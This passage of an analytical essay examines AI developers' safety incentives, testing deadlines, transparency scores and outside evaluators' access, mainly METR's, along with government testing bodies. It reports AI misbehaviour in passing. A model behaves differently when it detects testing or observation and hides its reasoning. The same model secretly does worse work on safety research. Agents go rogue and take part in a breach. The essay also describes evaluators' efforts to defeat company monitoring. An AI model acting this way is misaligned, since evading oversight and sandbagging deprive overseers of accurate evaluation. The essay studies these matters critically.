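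They also searched for words linked to eight high-stakes areas, such as "hospital", "disinformation" and "addictive". After dividing credit for papers with authors at several institutions, they found that 67 of 1,527 company papers, or 4%, concerned one of those areas. The 1,527 papers cover every aspect of generative AI, including making models more capable, so the 4% is a share of the companies' generative AI research as a whole, not of their safety research.

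The share for universities was 6% (217 of 3,578 papers). At that rate, companies would have published about 93 papers on these areas instead of 67. The difference is real but small, and neither group published much on them.

The areas differ more than the totals. The rates below come from dividing Strauss and colleagues' counts by each group's total output.

| Area | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
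| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (such as invented facts and coding errors) | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Effects on behaviour (such as flattery and persuasion) | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

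Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate and about misinformation at roughly a third of the universities' rate. This fits the externality model, in which companies care most about harm to their own customers. Medicine fits the model less well, because hospitals are customers.

For effects on behaviour, the two rates are almost the same. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from companies or universities on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Since universities neglected the subject too, companies' wish to protect their products can't fully explain the neglect.

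Strauss and colleagues put much of the blame on limited access to data. Companies can see how millions of people use their products, but they have legal and competitive reasons not to share the records, so university researchers rely on news reports and a few leaked or donated chat logs. If they are right, secrecy limits university research as well as what companies publish. Strauss and colleagues also blame the influence of people who worry about human extinction and therefore study the model rather than the product around it. Such beliefs could steer a company's research even if no money were at stake.

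The counts are rough. A paper was counted only if its title or abstract contained one of the chosen words, so the search could miss a paper about teenagers who fall in love with chatbots. Many papers that matched were not about risk. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones qualified as safety research. Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website, and 92 abstracts were missing. They also left out system cards, so the study is better evidence about what companies contribute to public research than about what they test.

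### Staff, money and computing power

Budgets would be more informative than papers, but the leading developers disclose little about them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information. One is how a company divides its computing power among the teams that build and release a model, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got no point for it. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer, all much smaller players in AI models, disclosed how they organise the staff who work on their models.

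Even the best disclosures don't list safety spending separately. IBM said its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for preliminary experiments, $2 million for the main training run and $2 million for the training and experiments that followed. Any spending on safety testing is included in those figures.

The best-known figure for safety spending comes from a pledge. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later. The 5% of computing power for safety in Gan's model of the AI race is an assumption, so it isn't evidence of actual spending either.

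Publications are a weak substitute for data on how much of their work AI companies devote to safety. About 16% of the company papers in Strauss and colleagues' sample concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the university papers. But companies can publish safety research more freely than the methods that make their models better, so the 16% figure probably overstates safety's share of their work.

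Secrecy is the most obvious explanation for the missing figures, because a company can easily count its own staff. Deciding which work counts as safety is harder. If training on human feedback counts, so does a large part of making any modern chatbot. Excluding it reduces Delaney and colleagues' count from 80 papers to 49. A company could make a single published percentage look large or small by choosing a definition, so the figure would mean little without a list of what it included.

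### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the change "reckless". When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework.

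The complaint was more widespread by July 2026. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers say they get far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks.

An automated benchmark can be run in a few days. METR's standard evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and the laboratory trial with beginners in biology took eight weeks. Short deadlines therefore make testers more likely to choose the tests that reveal least about risk.

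These accounts come from a small number of people, many of them anonymous, and don't establish an average for the industry. GPT-4's six months of testing is also a high baseline, because OpenAI had no comparable product on sale that a delay would hold back, at least until ChatGPT appeared. Developers now release models much more often, and a new one may differ only slightly from the last. But at one week of testing per model, a company would need 26 releases a year to match those six months.

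Some testing has also moved to earlier stages, so the time allowed for testing just before release doesn't include all of it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote on X that release is no longer the important barrier because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. If companies tested throughout training, a short final check might be reasonable. But the testers who spoke to Axios were describing the time they were given, and some of them still want outside testing to begin during training.

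Competition explains the shorter deadlines better than scientific difficulty does, because tests have become harder to build and run, which is a reason to allow more time. AI can speed up some of the work, but the testers evidently don't think it has made up for the weeks they lost.

### Did companies become less transparent?

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but much of the drop comes from changes to the index.

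Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 questions, revised another 36 and left nine unchanged. They also made several questions stricter. For example, a company used to get credit for any clear description of a model's abilities, and now has to list the ones it deliberately trained for.

The list of companies changed as well. Four of the 13 were new to the index: DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Leaving them out gives an average for the other nine of

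(13 × 40.69 − 86) / 9 ≈ 49

Excluding the newcomers removes around half of the 18-point fall. Stricter questions probably account for some of the rest, but the published averages can't show how much.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report on their practices, compared with 30% of those it contacted in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said such transparency was not appropriate for a company that sells to businesses.

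IBM also sells to businesses, and it scored 95. Some companies can evidently be open without ruining their business, although IBM has fewer valuable secrets to protect than a developer whose training methods are worth billions. Wan and colleagues note that the big US developers ranked in the middle, and suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have no incentive to earn a very high one.

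Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at the time, and only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. Stanford HAI found a similar imbalance in published benchmark scores. Wan and colleagues attribute the imbalance to incentives, because high ability scores attract customers while risk results can help someone sue. That seems the best explanation for what companies publish, since four of them showed that reporting risk results is possible. We can't tell from this how many of the other nine ran risk tests without publishing the results.

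### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts assigned the grades based on public evidence and a survey of the companies. The table shows these grades beside the transparency scores from 2025.

| Company | Overall safety grade | Grade for risk assessment | Answered the survey? | Transparency score |
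| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes | 46 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | Yes | 41 (Google) |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes | 31 |
| Z.ai | D− | F | Yes | not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | No | 26 (Alibaba) |
| xAI | F | D− | No | 14 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No | 32 |
| Mistral | F | F | No | 18 |

Meta's grade had risen since the previous edition, in December 2025, while the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen. Every company got its lowest grade, or tied for its lowest, on "existential safety", meaning its plans for keeping control of very powerful AI. The highest grade in that category was D+.

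The institute is not neutral. It organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers are prominent campaigners on AI risk. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own safeguards. This is a fair objection to some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework.

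The grades may also reflect disclosure more than safety. Every company that answered the survey ranked above every company that did not, and apart from DeepSeek, the ranking is close to the order of the transparency scores. Careful companies may also be more open, or reviewers may have had to mark a company down when they could find no evidence of what it did. Public information isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, so the index is a better guide to which companies can show that they take precautions than to whose models are least likely to cause harm.

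Still, the spread of grades suggests that gaps in the science aren't the only reason for weak testing. All nine companies face the same gaps and compete in much the same market. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C+ for risk assessment, so the companies with an F could do much better without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. Some of them have far less money than those three, but Alibaba hardly does.

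### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the new version no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The revised framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

OpenAI said that before using that clause, it would confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions. The rationale for the clause is presumably that strict safeguards on OpenAI's model would prevent less harm if criminals could already get dangerous help from another company's, but that doesn't justify adding a second source of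 harm.

Luisa Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, treats the clause as a sign that competitive pressure has influenced the company's own rules. That reading is hard to avoid, because a rival's behaviour triggers the clause. In theory, such a clause could also discourage recklessness through the threat of retaliation, as can happen in any repeated race. That works only if every company cares about retaliation, and with many developers in the market, the least careful could end up setting the standard for the rest.

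Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its 2023 commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that the world might end up less safe if it stopped while less careful developers carried on. It also said that the science of evaluation was not good enough to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.

The argument about rivals is the familiar logic of a race. It is strongest if Anthropic really is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, but every developer can say this about itself. The argument about evaluation is that the science is difficult, and the inconclusive tests for biological weapons in May 2025 support it. But unclear results don't favour carrying on over stopping, and on that occasion Anthropic responded by adding safeguards. The difference by 2026 was that Anthropic might lose more by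 being cautious, so competition seems to have influenced the decision more than scientific difficulty did.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four now made their commitments depend on competitors. Its reviewers accused the companies of changing the standards they had set for themselves, criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group, and urged Anthropic to reverse its decision.

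### When companies did slow down

Companies sometimes give things up for safety, which makes the incentive models harder to believe. Rodriguez writes that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. The company used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests.

The tests were only partly successful. Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. So the company was willing to pay for more testing but not to wait for an answer. The testers couldn't provide one because of the scientific difficulty, and OpenAI most likely didn't wait because of competition.

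A company acting only in its own interest might also have paused, because a model that is good at hacking can damage its own developer. OpenAI had reason to know this after the Hugging Face breach. The pause is therefore weaker evidence of altruism than it would be if only people outside the company had been at risk.

OpenAI also publishes evidence against its own models. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, from October 2026, reported that the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. The next month OpenAI published a study showing that GPT-6 Astra had been doing worse work on some safety research without saying so, which suggests the company is at least sometimes willing to look for bad news and release it. But OpenAI chooses which cases to release, and outsiders can't tell whether the 19 are most of them or a small sample.

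Both companies and Google DeepMind have also made a good deal of safety work freely available. In Strauss and colleagues' data, other researchers cited each company's safety papers far more often than those of any of the six universities. This doesn't fit the prediction that companies will wait for rivals to develop general methods. Reputation, recruitment and employees' convictions are probably part of the reason they share it.

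On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced the most deliberate slowdown so far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

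The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is at most half a day for each week of delay. One likely reason the effect is so small is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its rivals have not made a matching promise.

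Even a delay that does little to slow AI down can help with measurement, depending on when it comes. Delaying training by six weeks gives testers more time to build better tests, but no new model to try them on. Holding back a finished model for fourteen days is more useful to them, because that is long enough for an evaluation like METR's and considerably longer than some testers say they now get.

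## Who tests AI from outside, and on whose terms?

Extra time before a release helps outside testers only if the developer gives them access to the model. Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that access for organisations such as METR still depended on company policy. The developer decides who may test an unreleased model and how much they see, and it often has a say in what they publish.

### The evaluators and their money

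Most of METR's funding comes from donations. Its listed donors include the Audacious Project (a funding programme run from TED), individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts a significant amount of free use of the companies' models.

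Money is probably no longer METR's main constraint, though donations can't buy access to unreleased models. METR's *Updates* reports that the organization raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is about 60 times the $1.15 million it would cost to time people on a set of 128-hour tasks.

Epoch AI also depends on donors. Its *Funders* lists $22.7 million in October 2026 and $600,000 for computing costs in July, both from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Redwood Research, which has worked with METR on several investigations, and Apollo Research are two other prominent outside groups. EquiStamp, a company that sells evaluation work, needs clients rather than donors.

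Donors can create conflicts of interest too. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht points out that many prominent evaluators share funders with groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations. Opponents can then say that the same donors pay for the tests and for the campaign to require them. Leicht's other example is Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while involved with Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Hendrycks later resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks it reduced support for the bill.

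### How an engagement runs

An outside evaluation usually begins when a developer invites an evaluator to test a model. The two sides sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the developer provides access. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the model by a codename.

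Developers have good reason to want such precautions, because every outsider who holds their secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of the terms on which outsiders test AI. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version without the usual refusals, and the model's raw reasoning text. It also supplied a guide to running the model in OpenAI's own agent software, answers to a questionnaire, and information about internal incidents.

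OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's text before METR could publish it. METR considers it reasonable for a developer to check a report for trade secrets, and had an informal understanding that OpenAI would not use the review to approve or reject conclusions about risk. METR says the review did not lead it to change its conclusions or tone. It could publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on information it had shared in confidence. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

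If developers can veto publication, the published reports are weaker evidence even if none has been blocked, because readers can't be sure that none has. Suppose evaluators write ten reports, three of them unfavourable, and developers block two of the three. Readers would see eight reports, one of them unfavourable, and put the share of unfavourable reports at 12.5% instead of 30%.

Developers have let outside testers publish a fair amount of criticism. In March and October 2026, METR described weaknesses its researchers had found in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. In May, METR (2026) released two versions of its review of an Anthropic risk report, the second of which accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's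 public risk report from August "overall understates" how much the company's progress had sped up. These cases make it unlikely that either company routinely blocks criticism, though they don't rule out an occasional veto.

### What each kind of access allows

The table lists the main kinds of access, roughly from the least to the most.

| What the tester gets | What the tester can conclude | What stays uncertain |
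| --- | --- | --- |
| A rate-limited interface | The model can do at least the tasks it completed | Whether more attempts or fewer refusals would reveal more |
| A version without refusals | Failures are probably due to lack of ability, not refusal | How well the released safeguards work |
| Raw reasoning text | Whether the model wrote about cheating or about being in a test | Whether it can plan such things without writing them down |
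| The developer's answers to questions | How large the risk is if the answers are true | Whether they are true |
| Unredacted risk reports | Whether the developer's evidence supports its argument | Whether the developer left out other evidence |
| Internal incident records | How agents have misbehaved in real work | How many incidents the developer missed or withheld |
| Internal data and staff interviews | Whether the developer's public account matches its own records | Whatever the company considers too sensitive to share |

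Axios reports that researchers with the lowest level of access often share a single interface with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. By the 3/*n* rule, a tester who can send only 1,000 requests can't show that the rate of harmful answers is below three in 1,000, even if none of the answers are harmful.

Even with more access, testers still have to take some things on trust. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, it concluded that further development over the next six months would pose little risk of an AI takeover if trends held. That conclusion depended partly on OpenAI's assurances that it had not trained the model to hide its reasoning, had not suppressed relevant abilities and knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results. METR listed these assurances and said it had not verified them. This is a sensible way to report such a result,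 because readers can see which assumptions it depends on.

Outside reviewers can also work from a company's documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. For the risk report of February 2026, METR read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the company had removed from the public version. It also got answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with this material can find gaps in an argument, but would need to be able to search the company's records to look for evidence that the company did not mention.

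Incident records let evaluators study agent behavior that nobody had designed a test for. After the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack. Their August report revealed much about the scale of the breach and the agents' behavior. But the researchers called their investigation "brief", and they could do it only because OpenAI agreed.

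### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The deepest access so far led to a report that readers could only partly check. Four METR researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published their findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), the blogger Zvi quotes METR's description of what Anthropic shared with it. The material included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and some topics were off limits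 in the interviews.

This access changed the result. The scores of unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress had been steady apart from one jump, at Claude Mythos. Zvi notes that anyone who looked only at public models could argue this. Anthropic had already published an estimate that its progress was 1.7 times as fast as before, and METR's figure was 1.9 with the newer models included.

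In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to describe its access in general terms, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether a finding depended on them. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

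ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a reply by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. McCandlish wrote that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, many of which matched his. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Only the second reason is about public safety, and since the same redactions serve both, outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

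Readers disagreed about what the report established. Zvi thought it confirmed a grim trend and urged Congress to demand the full text. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much", and reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR also wanted far more concrete evidence in the debate. Later that month, OpenAI published more detailed data about itself and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. The results may reflect a real difference between the companies, but readers can examine OpenAI's smaller effect more closely than Anthropic's larger one.

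Both METR and a company insider accept that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose faster than before, so that finding is fairly secure. METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI but calls that figure very uncertain. It also tentatively concludes that no obvious bottleneck will slow Anthropic down, but readers have little basis for judging this view because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A second evaluator with the same access could have checked METR's reasoning without Anthropic revealing anything more to its rivals.

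Some critics doubt METR's independence as well as its evidence. METR disclosed that one co-author had received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down. Under METR's updated policy, that person would now have to withdraw from the work. No METR employee held shares in Anthropic at the time, but METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Mother Jones mentions that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, which makes it more important that others can check the work.

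### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who can explain a company's records to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

The three gave their side in public posts and a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI gave "the way I communicated with METR" as the reason for the firing, but provided no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI had lost trust in him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said that OpenAI had dismissed her for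 accessing an executive's email, and that she still had access from earlier work because the IT department had not removed it.

The researchers considered these reasons pretexts. In The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak attributes the firings to months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that, according to the letter, they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

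OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and had done so more than once. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also said it agreed with the letter about keeping models monitorable and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. METR declined to comment.

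Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they have not seen it. The accounts are also partly compatible, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful work with an evaluator. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi quotes an earlier post in which Korbak criticised much of what OpenAI did and was glad to be allowed to say so. OpenAI had evidently tolerated some open criticism, which counts a little against the researchers' explanation.

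Whoever is right, the dismissals could discourage cooperation with evaluators, because employees who don't know which conversations with METR could get them fired have a good reason to say less. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the affair as a reason to stop working with METR altogether. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week attempt by one of its employees and one from Redwood to defeat OpenAI's monitoring, so the company had at least not stopped the publication of critical work.

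### Does dependence on goodwill slow better tests?

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. Chan thinks short testing periods, restricted interfaces and expensive benchmarks all follow from this. A new test can take a year to build, and an evaluator has less reason to build one if it can't count on access to the models. Evaluators may also avoid tests likely to embarrass the companies, and confidentiality can keep other researchers from learning which methods worked.

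Favouring alarming results may also distort testing. Leicht, writing when OpenAI's o1 was recent, argues that striking results about a model's abilities can serve as publicity for its developer, because a model that can scheme or hack sounds powerful. Developers can encourage such results through the access they grant and what they feature in system cards. Journalists like them too. A model that schemes in 1% of trials makes almost as good a headline as one that does so in 50%, so evaluators get little reward for measuring the rate carefully.

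METR's Anthropic report fits this argument in some ways. It came out shortly before the company's stock market debut, and a developer whose models are improving at twice the old rate may appeal to investors. But Anthropic removed much of the strongest evidence, and McCandlish stressed how hard the speedup was to measure, both of which would be odd choices for a publicity campaign. A result can be both good publicity and a real warning, so its publicity value is weak evidence of whether it is correct.

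Leicht also worries that alarming results will lose their force if developers release the models anyway. If nothing bad then happens, sceptics can cite the earlier warnings as false alarms. Leicht proposes attaching a clear recommendation to each result, from "don't release this" to "release it without limits", and saying whether the concern is about the current model or future ones. METR partly did this for GPT-5.6 Sol when it said the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement.

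On the other hand, much of the method has developed through voluntary access. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues that research alone could take decades to produce a mature way of managing AI risk, so companies should try rough practices early and revise them often, as they do with products. Karnofsky wants critics to ask how often a company revises its practices and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed, rather than how rigorous the first version is. METR similarly argues that informal pilots let both sides work out the details of testing arrangements without the friction of formal oversight.

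The record partly supports this view. In 2023 METR's predecessor tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself. By 2026 METR was attacking monitoring systems from inside two companies and examining one company's unreleased models. No formal regime required the developers to allow this, but goodwill was only part of the reason they did. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators more access in response to the alarm that followed the Hugging Face breach. Voluntary access seems to work well for inventing methods but to do little to guarantee that anyone will use them when the results might be damaging.

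### Four ways to change the terms

The main proposals deal with different parts of this dependence.

| Proposal | Who chooses the tester? | Does it give a right to see unreleased models? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled funding | An independent fund | No | Developers can still refuse access |
| Licensed auditors | Usually the developer, from an approved list | Only if the law requires an audit | Auditors may go easy on clients |
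| Legal protection for researchers | Researchers choose themselves | No | Covers mostly public products and staff who speak up |
| Resident examiners | A regulator | Yes | Examiners may grow close to the company or act too late |

With pooled funding, developers or donors pay into a common fund, and an independent board decides which evaluators get the money. No developer could then punish a critical evaluator by hiring a different one. METR already receives money from pooled charitable funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy. Pooled funding would matter more to evaluators that now need developers as clients.

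Licensing would set minimum standards of skill and independence, and an auditor that ignored them could lose its licence. Financial auditing works this way, but companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Arthur Andersen earned large fees from the energy company Enron and approved its misleading accounts until Enron collapsed in 2001. Leicht proposes commercial evaluators with no political mission, hired by government institutes or civil society groups instead of developers. That would remove the conflict of interest created when developers pay their own evaluators. Licensing would still require an agreed standard for a good test, and AI tests go out of date quickly.

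A law could protect outside researchers from lawsuits and account closures when they test public products in good faith. It could also protect employees from dismissal when they share safety information with an approved evaluator, within rules about what they may share. In a case like OpenAI's, a tribunal could examine the company's evidence in private and decide whether it had a fair reason for the dismissal. Such a law would encourage people to speak up, but it would not give anyone access to unreleased models.

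Resident examiners would do the most to secure access. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, and it compares such evaluators to bank examiners. Altman also supports the idea. But METR's staff would not have a bank examiner's powers. A bank examiner works for a regulator, which can order the bank to change what it does, and the bank can't refuse the examiner or edit the findings. US law also generally bars a bank's senior examiner from taking a job there for a year after leaving the regulator.

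Bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, so the public would still have to trust them unless the law also required a published summary. Examiners may also fail to use their authority. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had identified serious weaknesses but did not make the bank fix them in time.

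## Have governments, insurers and customers shortened the delay?

Governments founded testing institutes soon after AI became a public concern, but took years to pass rules that developers must follow. Of the insurers that have acted, most have tried to avoid AI losses rather than measure them, and there is little evidence that customers ask for safety results.

The table counts the months from August 2023, by which time most American adults were more concerned than excited about AI.

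| Measure | In effect from | Months after August 2023 | Must developers take part? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British testing institute | November 2023 | 3 | No |
| First US testing agreements | August 2024 | 12 | No |
| EU duty to evaluate the riskiest general-purpose models | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) | 24 (36) | Yes |
| California's disclosure law | January 2026 | 29 | Yes, but they choose the tests |
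| US federal testing framework | August 2026 | 36 | No |
| Illinois audits | 2028 | at least 53 | Yes |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, but the EU added the Act's duties for general-purpose models only afterwards.

### The national institutes

Britain moved fastest, announcing a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023 with about £100 million and turning it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical bodies with no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office, which opened in early 2024 with €46.5 million, also enforces the AI Act. By 2026 eleven jurisdictions had an institute or a similar body, according to *A five-step roadmap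 to closing the AI evaluation gap*.

The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It publishes much of its software, including Inspect, a free tool for running evaluations. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In one session, its staff sent thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot until it produced instructions for making anthrax.

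The institute can also work quickly. It was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Claude Mythos Preview, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But Anthropic could have refused access, and the institute can't stop a release.

Accounts differ on how much the institute learns about how companies build their models. The Star reports that the institute's researchers get no information about how developers train leading models, while the institute's website mentions "privileged access to their development approaches". Perhaps both are true of different companies, but in either case the companies decide what to share.

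The American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff in 2024. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it still gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. METR raised commitments worth seven times the American institute's annual budget in six months.

The centre has also had little stability. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and its name has since changed again. In the spring of 2026 a new director was dismissed after four days, which Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* links to White House concern about the director's ties to Anthropic. The next director resigned within months, and the centre still had no permanent head in November. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by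 House Science* (2026), a House of Representatives committee voted in June to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, but it still depends on the administration's support.

### Tests that the public cannot see

The American centre, CAISI, is small but has done a lot of testing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave the centre versions with reduced safeguards or none.

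Outsiders learn less from this work than they used to. Mahasenan (2026) reports in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* that the White House told the centre in June to stop publishing its evaluations. ABC News confirms that publication stopped and adds that in August members of Congress began asking why. Officials can still use the unpublished results, but a hospital choosing a model or an insurer setting a price cannot.

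The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a second secret process. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a licensing requirement.

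Thirty days would be enough for an evaluation like METR's, but not for a long laboratory trial. The framework covers only hacking in any case.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the administration said it had finished the framework on time. Only participating companies would see it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Sixty days is very fast for government work, but outsiders cannot tell what the government produced in that time.

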